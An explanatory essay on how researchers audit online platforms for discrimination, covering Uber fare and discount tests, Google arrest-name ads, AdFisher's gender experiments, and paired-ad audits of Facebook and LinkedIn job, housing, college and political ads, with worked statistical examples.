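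An auditor can also affect prices without creating demand. In *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025) compared Uber and Lyft prices in New York using one phone and new accounts. They checked the apps in random order and modelled their requests on trips at least two minutes apart, so that one request would not interfere with the next. Even so, 90% of their Uber quotes came with a discount, which settled at about 30% after two days. Lyft offered none. The researchers suspect that Uber was responding to a customer who kept checking prices but never took a ride. They could not test this with a single account, so they compared prices before discounts.

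The in-person test in Portland had a similar problem. It matched riders with drivers in the same place and found that the companies kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber objects that drivers earn less when they are already next to the passenger, which makes its share look larger. Uber puts its usual share at about 20%, but that figure excludes insurance costs, which Consumer Reports counts as part of the company's share.

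### How large and how false?

Uber says that more than 80% of the starting fares in the partial data it received were within 5% of the median for their route. This is compatible with Consumer Reports' finding of large gaps, because a gap between the highest and lowest groups depends on a few unusual prices. For example, one volunteer had mistakenly checked the price of booking a car in advance, which usually costs more. The correction removed that person's five prices, which lowered the median gap from 49.8% to 42.4%. A better summary would also report how far a typical volunteer's price was from the median.

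Consumer Reports also concluded that 12.4% of advertised discounts were false (10.8% before the correction). According to its letter to the Federal Trade Commission, dated 7 July 2026, it counted a discount as false if the reduced price was still higher than the median price without a discount for the same route. Uber's reply gives the example of a route with a median of $10, where a promotion reduces a rider's fare from $12 to $11. Under Consumer Reports' rule, that discount counts as false even though the rider saved a dollar.

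Uber is right that the rule will misclassify some real discounts if starting fares vary for market reasons, but its argument doesn't easily explain exact matches. On a route in Florida, one volunteer, Tessa, saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95. Another, Chuck, saw $65.95 with nothing crossed out, and 40 others saw almost the same price. A genuine discount from an unusually high fare would be unlikely to match Chuck's price to the cent.

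Tessa's screen also said "Fares lower than usual", which Uber describes as a comparison with past prices and not a promotion. That would explain why Tessa and Chuck had the same fare, but not why Chuck saw no higher price crossed out. Uber's main defence is that its prices change nearly every second. Consumer Reports argues in its letter that, if so, Uber may have no former price to discount from. Under federal guidance, an advertised former price must be one the seller really offered for a reasonably substantial period.

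### A test that could settle it

An auditor could combine the methods in these studies to test one trait at a time. For example, to test whether Uber charges frequent riders a higher starting fare, the auditor could open 40 accounts and have a randomly chosen half take regular rides for two months. Then, in each test round, two accounts from one half and one from the other would request the same trip within a few seconds, in random order. A script would record the exact time of each request and keep starting fares separate from discounts.

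The two similar accounts are a control pair, and the third shows whether riding history affects the fare. If the market moves between requests, random ordering ensures that the movement favours each group about equally often. Suppose the fare difference between a frequent and an infrequent rider varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 5%. Over 400 independent rounds, the standard error of the average difference is 5%/√400 = 0.25%, so a 1% surcharge should be clearly visible.

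The auditor needs many accounts because each one may stay in the same test group throughout, as browsers did on Expedia. Precision therefore depends on the number of accounts as well as rounds. Both halves would also have to check prices equally often, because checking may lead to discounts.

The auditor could test whether their own requests register as demand by having the script send 40 extra requests in randomly chosen rounds and checking whether fares rise. The other rounds would use only three requests, with several minutes between them.

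The main expense would be two months of real rides, and the answer would cover only riding history. Uber could provide an answer faster. After publication, it used the anonymised data to identify the volunteers and match them to its own records, according to Consumer Reports. Those records may well show when each request arrived and what went into each fare. But the only findings from this matching that the correction mentions are mistakes by three volunteers. The lead investigator, Derek Kravitz, told The Capitol Forum that he now has to explain to volunteers that the company identified them.

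## Do ads differ by the race or gender of the person they concern?

Audits of Google's ads in 2012 and 2014 found differences by race and gender, but the auditors could not establish the cause. An outsider can see which ad appeared, but not how the advertiser, rival advertisers' bids, the platform's predictions and past users' clicks each affected the choice.

### Names and arrest records

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, examined the ads that appear when someone searches for a person by name. Many came from Instant Checkmate, which sells public records such as addresses and criminal histories. Some of its ads were neutral, while others put "Arrested?" after the person's name or offered to check for arrests. A search for "Latanya Sweeney" produced an arrest ad, although the company had no arrest record under that name. Sweeney suspected that arrest ads appeared more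 often for names given mostly to black babies.

The ads appeared only when a search matched an exact first and last name, so Sweeney needed the names of real people. She took 63 first names, mostly from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with CVs and a study of Californian birth records. She then searched the web for people with these first names and collected 2,184 full names, some of professionals and some of people active on social media. Among the people whose photographs were available, 88% of those with "black" first names appeared to be black and 96% of those with "white" first names appeared to be white.

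In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried ads supplied by Google. She was studying the race of the person searched for, not of the person searching, so an employer of any race who looked up a job applicant might see the same ad. A difference of this kind is not personalisation, and an audit that compared sock puppets of different races would have missed it.

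| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Share suggesting an arrest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | Black | 488 | 60% |
| Reuters | White | 638 | 48% |
| Google | Black | 366 | 92% |
| Google | White | 66 | 80% |

Sweeney used a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if race made no difference. On Reuters, 599 of the 1,126 ads (53%) suggested an arrest. At that rate, the 488 ads for black names should have included about 260 arrest ads, but they included 291. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The difference on Google would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times.

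The test treats every ad as independent, which is doubtful because people with the same first name often got similar ads. For example, 38 of the 47 ads for people called Dustin, a mostly white name, suggested an arrest, compared with only two of the eight for people called Imani, a mostly black name. The finding still holds under a stricter test that counts each first name once. On Reuters, the average share of ads suggesting an arrest was then 59% for the 31 black names with results and 47% for the 31 white ones, a gap that chance would produce about once in 200 times.

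The way Sweeney ran the searches may also have exaggerated the difference between black and white names. A script searched for 812 of the names, and Sweeney searched for the rest by hand. The scripted names were probably all white, because 15 of the white first names account for exactly 812 people and produced almost no ads on Google. Google may have shown fewer ads for them because it shows fewer ads to scripts. But the difference remains without those 15 first names. On Reuters, the share of arrest ads for white names falls to 45%. On Google, there were about 44 Instant Checkmate ads per 100 black names and 12 per 100 white names, a much larger gap than the one in the ads' wording.

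### What could have caused the arrest ads?

An advertiser gives Google a list of search terms, a bid and often several versions of the ad. Google shows all the versions equally often at first, then favours those that get more clicks. Sweeney did not determine what caused the racial difference, and there are at least four possible explanations.

Instant Checkmate may have supplied arrest ads more often for black names. Its founders told Sweeney that they had assigned wording by last name, not first name, but she could not check this from outside. Alternatively, the company may have supplied the same ads for all names, and users may have clicked on the arrest versions more often when the name sounded black. Google's system would then have learned the users' bias. Rival advertisers may also have bid more for white names, which could explain why Instant Checkmate's ads appeared less often for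 those names, but not why their wording differed. Finally, something in Google's own system may have been responsible, such as how it predicts clicks for rare names.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, tested several of these explanations by running their own ad. In 2019 they advertised government jobs, targeting searches for 865 full names that combined Sweeney's first names with common last names. They used the same wording and maximum bid for every name. After six weeks, Google still considered the ad eligible to appear for 22% of the black names but only 11% of the white ones.

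Users' clicks did not explain this gap, since average click rates were almost identical (0.53% for black names and 0.56% for white ones). Rival bids explained some of it. An advertiser had to bid slightly more to reach the first page for white names, and accounting for this reduced the gap from about 10 percentage points to 6.5. Lambrecht and Tucker call the role of price small, which seems an understatement.

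Their main explanation is that Google took longer to score the ad for the black names. Google gives an ad a quality score for each search term, based partly on expected clicks, but only after the ad has appeared a number of times. This ad always scored badly. People search for the white names more often, so the ad appeared an average of 88 times per white name and 13 times per black name. By the end, Google had scored the ad for 95% of the white names and 74% of the black ones. Suppose Google needs 100 views to reject a bad ad. If one name gets 300 searches and another gets 3,000, the ad will appear in a third of the searches for the first name but only about 3% of those for the second.

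Slow learning may partly explain Sweeney's results, but the experiment does not show that it did. It measured whether Google would allow the ad to appear, and the ad never appeared for 108 of the black names. It also used only one wording. Slow learning would produce more arrest ads for black names only if the arrest wording was the less popular one and Google had already dropped it for many white names. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that advertisers' own policies may also have contributed.

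### Browsers set to male or female

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, assigned gender at random, which Sweeney could not do with people's names. This was possible because Google had a page where users could see and edit the profile it used to choose ads. Their program, AdFisher, opens new browsers with no history, changes one setting in some of them and collects the ads that each one gets.

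In the best-known experiment, in May 2014, AdFisher ran 1,000 browsers and randomly set half to female and half to male. Each browser visited the top 100 employment websites, then repeatedly loaded the *Times of India* website and recorded the text ads that Google placed there.

The researchers' computer could run only ten browsers at a time, and ads change from hour to hour. AdFisher therefore ran the browsers in blocks of ten, with five set to each gender, and compared them only within a block. Because it assigned the gender settings at random, any difference between the groups had to come from those settings or chance.

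The browsers saw more than 43,000 ads, with hundreds of different titles. An auditor who searched them all for a lopsided ad would be sure to find one, even if gender had no effect. AdFisher avoids this by splitting the data. It used 900 browsers to train a classifier, a statistical model that predicted a browser's gender from the ads it had seen, and tested it on the other 100. The number of correct predictions was the test statistic, the measure of how much the groups differed. The classifier got 93 right, compared with about 50 expected from random guessing.

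### How does a permutation test work?

AdFisher uses a permutation test to determine whether chance could explain such a result. In a made-up example, three browsers set to male receive 5, 4 and 2 ads for career coaching, and three set to female receive 3, 1 and 0. The male browsers receive 11 of the 15 ads. If gender had no effect, each browser would have received the same ads under either setting, so the auditor can shuffle the labels and recount the ads received by the browsers now labelled male.

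There are 20 ways to label three of the six browsers "male". In two of them, the browsers labelled male saw at least 11 ads in total. These are the real labelling and the one that picks the browsers that saw 5, 4 and 3 ads. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if gender has no effect, is therefore 2/20, or 10%. That is above the usual limit of 5%, so the auditor cannot rule out chance.

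Suppose a second block of six browsers gives the same numbers. The auditor shuffles labels only within each block, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 arrangements. The male browsers have now seen 22 ads in total, and only 8 of the 400 arrangements give a total that high, so the p-value falls to 2%.

AdFisher applies the same procedure to the classifier's correct guesses. There are about 10²⁴ ways to label the 100 test browsers, so it tries a million of them at random. For the May experiment, Datta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0000053. This is a cautious upper estimate for the case where none of the million shuffles does as well as the real labels.

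Unlike the chi-square test, this method doesn't assume that the observations are independent. They may not be, because showing an ad to one browser uses up money the advertiser might have spent showing it to another.

### The career-coaching ads

The two ads that best identified a male browser came from one career-coaching service and advertised executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The ads that best identified a female browser were for a general job-listing service and a car dealer.

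The researchers ran five experiments on gender, and only this one found a significant difference.

| Experiment | Correct guesses | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May, *Times of India*, after job sites | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| July, *The Guardian*, after job sites | 57% | 0.12 |
| July, *Times of India*, after job sites and ten popular sites | 56% | 0.14 |
| July, *Times of India*, after job sites | 55% | 0.20 |
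| May, *Times of India*, no job sites | 48% | 0.77 |

When the researchers repeated the original experiment in July, the coaching service's ads appeared only 48 times, all to male browsers. This matches the earlier pattern but is too little data to establish it. The May finding is well supported for one advertiser in one month, but it's poor evidence about job ads in general. By contrast, the researchers found a significant effect in all four experiments in which some browsers visited websites about substance abuse, and each time only those browsers got ads for a particular rehabilitation centre.

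Random assignment shows that the gender setting changed the ads, but not who used the setting to select them. The coaching service may have targeted men, which Google allowed, or targeted some other trait more common among men. Other advertisers may have outbid it for women. Men may have clicked on its ads more often in the past, or Google's system may have predicted that they would. Datta and colleagues say that who is to blame depends on which explanation is correct, and that only Google and the advertiser had the information to determine that.

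### Finding effects by chance

At a 5% significance level, about one test in 20 finds an effect where none exists. An auditor who tests 40 combinations of ads and traits on a platform that treats everyone alike should expect two false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. An auditor who publishes only the "significant" results could then report discrimination that doesn't exist.

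The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Datta and colleagues used a slightly less strict version called Holm-Bonferroni. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, then the next smallest by one less, and stops at the first result that is not below 5%. For the five gender experiments, the smallest p-value, from May, becomes 0.0000053 × 5 = 0.0000265, which is significant. The next becomes 0.12 × 4 = 0.48, so the other four results are not significant. The May result would remain significant even if multiplied by 21, the number of experiments the researchers ran on all subjects, which gives about 0.0001.

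AdFisher tests one trait at a time, which is slow when an auditor wants to know which of hundreds of emails or websites triggered each of thousands of ads. *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015) presents a system for this problem that places many inputs at random in a few accounts and works out which input best explains where each ad appeared.

A small number of accounts can be enough to identify which email triggered an ad. Suppose an auditor has 20 Gmail accounts and puts each test email into ten of them, chosen at random. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, so two emails will rarely go to exactly the same accounts. If an ad appears only in the ten accounts that contain an email about debt, that email is the likely trigger.

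Sunlight first uses part of the data to produce such guesses and puts them into a form people can understand. It then tests them on data it has set aside and corrects the p-values for the number of guesses tested, with a stricter correction when there are more guesses. Lecuyer and colleagues found that Sunlight can therefore confirm more effects when its first stage makes fewer bad guesses, even if that stage misses some real effects. The project's website describes this as a trade-off between how many hypotheses an auditor can make and how much confidence each one deserves.

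The researchers used Sunlight to study tens of thousands of ads in Gmail and on other websites. They found evidence against two of Google's statements that it did not target ads on sensitive or prohibited topics. Like AdFisher, Sunlight can identify the input that triggered an ad but not which company decided to use that input.

### An ad that cost more to show to women

Researchers can rule out discrimination by the advertiser if they place the ad themselves. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser wanted it to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it.

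*Algorithmic Bias?* attributes the gap to price. Many advertisers want to reach young women (particularly those aged 25 to 34, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, a Canadian management institute). Showing them ads therefore costs more, so a system that tries to get the most from an advertiser's budget will show the ad to more men. The researchers found the same pattern on other major digital platforms.

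In a made-up auction, an ad for science careers is worth 0.20 for both Ann and Ben. A clothing shop that wants young female customers has an ad worth 0.25 for Ann and does not try to reach Ben. Ann therefore sees the clothing ad and Ben sees the science ad, even though the science advertiser wanted to reach both and the platform predicted they were equally likely to respond. The clothing shop has affected who hears about science careers without knowing the science ad exists.

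Price explains why a neutral ad could reach fewer women, but it may not be the only cause. Advertisers cannot see a platform's prediction for each user, so Lambrecht and Tucker could not directly measure whether those predictions widened or narrowed the gap. The explanation also may not apply to other advertising systems. In their later experiment with names on Google, they concluded that price was not the main factor.

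According to the 2024 paper, platforms no longer let advertisers target housing, credit and job ads by traits such as gender, race and age. This makes it harder for an advertiser to deliberately exclude women from a job ad, but does not remove the other causes of skew. Later auditors used paired ads to separate the platform's role from the effect of bids from other advertisers.

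## How can an auditor show that the platform itself skewed an ad's audience?

An auditor who buys the ads, as Lambrecht and Tucker did for some of the ads they studied, knows exactly what the advertiser asked for. The auditor can then use paired ads to separate the platform's treatment of an ad from everything else that affects who sees it.

Facebook gives every advertiser a running report of how often each ad has appeared, how many people have seen it, how many have clicked and what it has cost, broken down by age, gender and region. An auditor can buy two ads with different content but the same target audience, budget, objective and running time, and compare their reports. Rivals' bids and differences in who is online affect both ads, so any difference in who sees them has to come from how the platform treats their content.

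An auditor should compare the ad's audience with the other ad's, because an even split can be a misleading baseline. Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of people and shows the ad only to those it can match to an account. For their 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of black and white people, but the matched audience was about 43% black and 57% white. An ad whose audience was 43% black would therefore have had no racial skew.

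### Budget, text and pictures

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues were the first to audit Facebook with paired ads. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To get audiences without a demographic slant, they generated 20 lists of a million random phone numbers, and Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users. Separate lists kept copies of an ad from bidding against each other. They repeated some experiments on all adult users in the United States.

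The researchers first tested the effect of budget by running one ad with six daily budgets, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The ad's content never changed, so it can't explain the difference. The result fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. After that, they gave all the ads in a comparison the same budget.

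The researchers then ran an ad for a bodybuilding website and one for cosmetics, without specifying a gender for either. On average, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% female. To find out which part of the ads caused this skew, they removed the headline, text and image, then restored them step by step. With only the link left, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the image brought back the full skew. When they swapped the two images, the skew shrank, and the ad with a bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split.

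Equal budgets do not entirely remove the effect of prices. Suppose an ad needs a total value of 0.25 to win an auction for a woman and 0.15 for a man. An ad that Facebook values at 0.30 for everyone will reach both, while one it values at 0.20 for everyone will reach only men. The audiences differ even though Facebook has predicted no difference between the sexes. But this effect can only push the lower-valued ad towards the cheaper group. In the first experiment, varying the budget across its whole range changed the audience's makeup by little more than ten percentage points, so this price effect could hardly explain the gap between the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads.

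### Pictures that only software can see

The skew is unlikely to have come from how people responded to the ads. If men clicked on the bodybuilding ad in its first few minutes, Facebook could have learned from those clicks and shown it to more men, but the skew was there from the start. When the researchers swapped the images of ads that had been running for six hours, the audiences also almost completely reversed within a short time, although men's and women's click rates hardly changed.

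For a stricter test, Ali and colleagues chose five images that would stereotypically interest men and five that would interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. To a person the copies looked like blank white squares, but the files still contained the pictures. (Facebook rejected fully transparent images because its software flagged them as duplicates.) The researchers ran the visible images, the transparent copies and five truly blank images at the same time, all with the same text and link.

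Among all American users, the audience was about 58% male for the "male" images and 44% male for the "female" ones. In the smaller phone-number audiences, the figures were 43% and 39%. The researchers detected no difference between the skew produced by the invisible images and that produced by the visible ones. Users can't react to a picture they can't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the images and used the result to choose the audience. It may well have learned which images to associate with men or women from how each group had reacted to earlier ads.

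### How can an auditor find out an audience's race?

Facebook reports the gender of an ad's audience but not its race. Ali and colleagues worked around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, address and race. They uploaded a list containing only white voters from one group of regions, including Raleigh, and only black voters from another, including Charlotte. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, the researchers could count that person as white.

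Regions can differ in other ways, so auditors also run the ad on a flipped list, with black voters from the first group of regions and white voters from the second. Suppose people in the Raleigh regions use Facebook more and make up 60% of any ad's viewers. A neutral ad will seem to have a 60% white audience with the original list and a 40% white audience with the flipped one. Averaging the two results gives the correct figure of 50%.

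About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen regions, who may have moved or been travelling, and the researchers had to ignore those deliveries. At Facebook's request, they relabelled their charts to show the "estimated" fraction of white users. The same technique works for any trait in the voter file, and later auditors used it for gender and political party.

### Ads for jobs and homes

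Ali and colleagues used an audience built this way to advertise eleven kinds of job, linking each ad to real vacancies. They ran five versions of the ad for each job, with photographs of a white man, a white woman, a black man, a black woman and no one. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% black for taxi driver jobs. Most of the differences between the 55 possible pairs of jobs remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

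The audiences for housing ads differed little by gender but considerably by race. They ranged from 51% to more than 72% black, depending on whether the home was for rent or sale and how expensive it seemed. A generic ad with no housing content, run at the same time, had an audience at the upper end of that range. The unusual ads were therefore those that reached relatively few black users, which a comparison with an even split would have hidden.

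These experiments rule out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of the skew and show that rival bids alone can't explain it. Facebook could still argue that it was only looking for qualified applicants, since most people with experience in forestry may be men.

### Jobs with the same requirements but different workforces

Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 audit to rule out the defence that a skewed audience reflects differences in qualifications. They paired jobs that require much the same qualifications but tend to employ different proportions of men and women. Delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart both require someone who can drive, but according to figures the researchers cite, 98% of Domino's drivers are men and more than 50% of Instacart's are women. If Facebook shows the Instacart ad to relatively more women than it does the Domino's ad, a difference in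 qualifications can't be the reason.

The Domino's figure comes from a pay report on British stores, while the ads were for jobs in North Carolina. This mismatch is a limited problem because the method only needs a difference that the platform could have learned. The other pairs of ads were for software engineers at Netflix and Nvidia, and for sales staff at a jeweller and a car dealer. The ads showed logos or offices instead of people, and the researchers ran each pair on three separate audiences.

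On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew toward the existing workforces. The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply, as many employers would, so Facebook might have argued that it was only following instructions. They therefore ran the ads again with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps were smaller, but seven of the nine comparisons still showed a significant skew. The advertiser's objective may have added to the skew, but it was not the sole cause.

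The audit doesn't rule out the possibility that women really are more interested than men in working for Instacart, and that Facebook predicted this correctly. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later study of ad delivery, points out that if groups respond at different rates, skew can serve advertisers even when the platform's predictions are perfectly accurate. But interest in a job is not a qualification for it, and Imana and colleagues argue that a platform may not be able to use such interest as a legal defence.

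### The two-proportion z-test

Two ads will rarely reach exactly the same proportion of women, even if the platform treats them identically. Auditors use a z-test to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of women who saw the two ads, n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the audiences, and p the proportion of women in both audiences combined, then

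z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose each ad gets 1,000 impressions, and women receive 45% of one ad's impressions and 40% of the other's. The combined proportion is 42.5%, so the standard error is √(0.425 × 0.575 × 0.002), or about 0.0221. Dividing the difference between the two proportions, 0.05, by the standard error gives a z of about 2.26.

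If the platform treated the ads alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so an auditor who uses the usual 5% limit would call this difference significant. It would not be significant under the stricter 1% limit that Ali and colleagues set, which requires a z above 2.576 or below −2.576. With 200 impressions per ad, the same percentages would give a z of only 1.01.

### What does a null result on LinkedIn show?

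Imana and colleagues ran the same pairs of ads on LinkedIn. LinkedIn doesn't report gender, so they targeted only male voters in half of North Carolina's counties and only female voters in the other half, which let them infer gender from county. Eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew. The ninth was barely significant, and the paper contradicts itself about the direction of the skew. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the ninth result is weak evidence of skew.

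The paper gives full counts for one of the three audiences. The table shows the share of women among the impressions for which the researchers could infer the viewer's gender.

| Job | Employer or industry with more women | Employer or industry with fewer women | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery driver | Instacart, 54.5% | Domino's, 49.2% | 5.3 points |
| Software engineer | Netflix, 53.1% | Nvidia, 52.7% | 0.5 points |
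| Sales | Reeds Jewelers, 46.4% | Leith Automotive, 52.5% | −6.1 points |

The differences point in both directions, as one would expect from chance, but the samples were small. The drivers' ads had 426 and 474 usable impressions, so a difference of 5.3 points gives a z of only about 1.6. A test of this size would miss a real skew of five points about two times in three. The audit is good evidence that LinkedIn had no large skew for these jobs, but three repetitions with so few impressions could easily have missed a small one.

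LinkedIn also hid the location of recipients in counties where only one or two people had seen an ad, so the researchers could not infer gender for 31% to 44% of impressions. They assumed that men and women were spread evenly across counties, in which case the missing data would not distort the result much.

A paired audit can also find no skew because the platform's software has not learned the difference between the two employers. LinkedIn might treat Domino's and Instacart alike and still skew ads for nurses and mechanics, whose work differs more visibly. The null result covers gender, three pairs of jobs and one objective in February 2021.

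### What did Facebook reply?

Facebook responded to the 2019 audit by saying that it stood "against discrimination in any form" and had announced important changes to its targeting tools, according to the marketing publication WARC. It also said it was considering more changes, Marketing Dive reported. But the auditors had not used those tools to exclude anyone. Ali and colleagues argue that restricting the tools may even give ad delivery more influence, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the choice to Facebook.

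In MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), a Facebook spokesperson responded to that year's audit by saying that the company's system used many signals to show people the ads they would be most interested in, and that the company understood the researchers' concerns. Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on both audits, said she had seen no noticeable change in how the algorithms worked since 2019. Facebook's reply is compatible with the audits' findings, since a platform would produce this kind of skew by predicting who will be interested in an ad.

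### College ads

Meta later changed how it delivers ads for housing, jobs and credit, but not for education. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested college ads between April 2023 and April 2024. They paired for-profit colleges with public ones because 25% of students at for-profit colleges are black, compared with 14% at public ones. Some for-profit colleges have a history of marketing aggressively to minorities, and studies have found that their students earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere.

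The researchers chose colleges that offer part-time degrees online and are not very selective. For example, they paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. The ads used the same wording apart from the college's name and showed a campus or logo. The researchers ran each pair on an original and a flipped audience, each made up of 15,000 black and 15,000 white voters.

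In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher proportion of black users. Five of the differences remained statistically significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction. The exception was one of the two tests on the pair of colleges whose student bodies differed least.

When the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, the gap widened for all three pairs. The pictures showed a black student for the for-profit college and a white student for the public college, matching most of each college's ads that included faces. The wider gap therefore results from both the advertiser's choice of picture and Meta's response to it.

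The same applies to another test, of three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action over deceptive marketing. DeVry University's ad reached an audience that was 52% black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. The difference was significant for two of the three pairs of colleges.

Two colleges are harder to match than two driving jobs. Black users may be more likely to have heard of Strayer or to have relatives who studied there, which would make its ad more relevant to them. The researchers acknowledge this and tried to limit it by choosing people in states with no particular tie to the colleges. Their claim of discrimination relies on the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which an unequal outcome can be enough to require a company to justify its practice, whatever the cause.

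The study also shows how much noise region coding can introduce. When the researchers repeated the experiment using Florida and North Carolina as the two regions, the same ad for a for-profit college had an audience that was about 52% black with the original list and 70% black with the flipped one. An auditor who had run that ad alone on one list could have reached a different conclusion depending on which list they used.

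### The person in the picture

Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, isolated how the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it. They bought 100 stock photographs, balanced by age, gender and race, and used each in an otherwise identical ad for a career guide. They inferred viewers' race from whether the ad was shown in Florida or North Carolina. Less than 1% of impressions fell outside the two states, so the researchers concluded that travel between them rarely led to a mistake about a viewer's race.

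The audience for ads with photographs of black people was 73.8% black, compared with 56.3% for ads with photographs of white people. The age and gender of the people pictured had less predictable effects. Pictures of children went mostly to women, but the audience for pictures of teenage girls was only 43% female. Facebook showed images of younger women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over.

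Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and facial expression, any of which might have influenced the software. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used an image generator to create faces, changing one trait while keeping the rest of the picture nearly constant. The racial skew persisted. On average, the audience was 81% black for ads with artificial black adults and 50% black for ads with artificial white adults.

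The researchers then put the artificial faces into job ads. The skew was smaller than before but still significant. In one pair of ads that differed only in the person shown, one audience was 56% white and the other 29%. If an employer uses a picture of a black worker to show everyone that it welcomes black applicants, Facebook might show the ad mostly to black users.

### Paying more to reach the other side

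Most of the same researchers applied the method to politics in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). They ran copies of real ads for Donald Trump and the left-wing presidential candidate Bernie Sanders, along with a neutral ad encouraging people to vote. Using region coding with North Carolina's party registrations, they found the audience was about 69% Democratic for the Sanders ad, 47% for the neutral ad and 39% for the Trump ad.

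They then tested what happens when a campaign tries to reach its opponents. Facebook let advertisers target people it had classified as conservative or liberal. The researchers ran all three ads to each group, asking Facebook to reach as many people as possible. The table shows the first day's results among conservatives.

| Ad | People reached | Cost per 1,000 impressions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
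| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

Among liberals the pattern reversed, and the Trump ad cost more. This rules out the explanation that Facebook simply considered one ad worse than the other, because a generally unappealing Sanders ad would have cost more in both groups. As the ads continued to run for a week, reaching a candidate's opponents still cost two to four times as much as reaching the same people with the rival candidate's ad.

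The researchers also tested whether users' reactions were responsible for the skew. They created three ads that looked identical, each with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Facebook automatically visits the page that an ad links to. The researchers' server recognised those visits and returned a copy of Trump's website for one ad, Sanders's for another and a neutral page for the third. Human visitors always went to the same official voting page.

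Users could not have told the three ads apart, but Facebook skewed them towards the side whose website its software had received. Reaching the same number of people on the other side cost up to 1.5 times as much. This result, like the one from the invisible images, shows that Facebook's own classification of an ad was enough to change its audience.

One experiment found no skew. When the researchers targeted people who had donated to Trump, Sanders or other Democrats, all three ads reached similar proportions of each party's donors. The researchers suspect that Facebook knew too little about these people's politics, but they could not check this.

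Auditors can study far more ads if they give up control over them. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2024) analysed 81,549 ads from the 2021 German federal election, with more than 1.1 billion impressions in total. Per euro spent, the Greens averaged 36 impressions and the far-right AfD 203. Every party except the Greens reached fewer women than its targeting implied.

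Bär and colleagues interpret this as a bias in Meta's algorithm towards populist parties, but their data can't establish that, because the parties ran different ads at different times and chose different audiences. For example, the Greens may have targeted people whom many other advertisers also wanted to reach. The study describes what real campaigns paid and whom they reached, which paired ads can't do, but it doesn't show how much of the difference Meta caused.

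### Few ads, few places, few categories

The experiments with paired ads measure only the delivery of the auditors' own ads, so they can't show how much skew there is in lumber ads generally, let alone in all job ads. Some evidence from other advertisers' ads also suggests that the platform skews delivery. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) examined the ads that real users saw. Even among ads with Facebook's default targeting, sensitive financial ads made up a share of the ads women saw that was 4.6 percentage points smaller, and scams went disproportionately to Hispanic participants. Because these ads weren't paired, competing advertisers' bids could have contributed to the differences. *Into the Unknown* has since measured skew in a live campaign that promoted resources for small-business owners.

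The findings on race come almost entirely from voters in North Carolina, with some from Florida. The evidence on gender is broader because Facebook reports gender everywhere. Ali and colleagues found similar effects across the United States, and the research group AlgorithmWatch replicated their findings with European audiences, according to Imana and colleagues.

Auditors have also mostly compared men with women and black people with white people. Facebook gives no detailed breakdown for users of other genders. The audits that coded race by region left out everyone who was neither black nor white, so they can't show whether Facebook skews job ads away from Asian or Hispanic users.

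Another problem is that the z-test assumes independent observations, but the 2021 job audit counted impressions, and one person may see an ad several times. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' campaigns, 34,480 people accounted for 80,758 impressions, or about 2.3 each. At that rate, the 1,000 impressions per ad in the worked example above would represent only about 430 people, and z would fall from 2.26 to about 1.5, too low for the difference to be significant.

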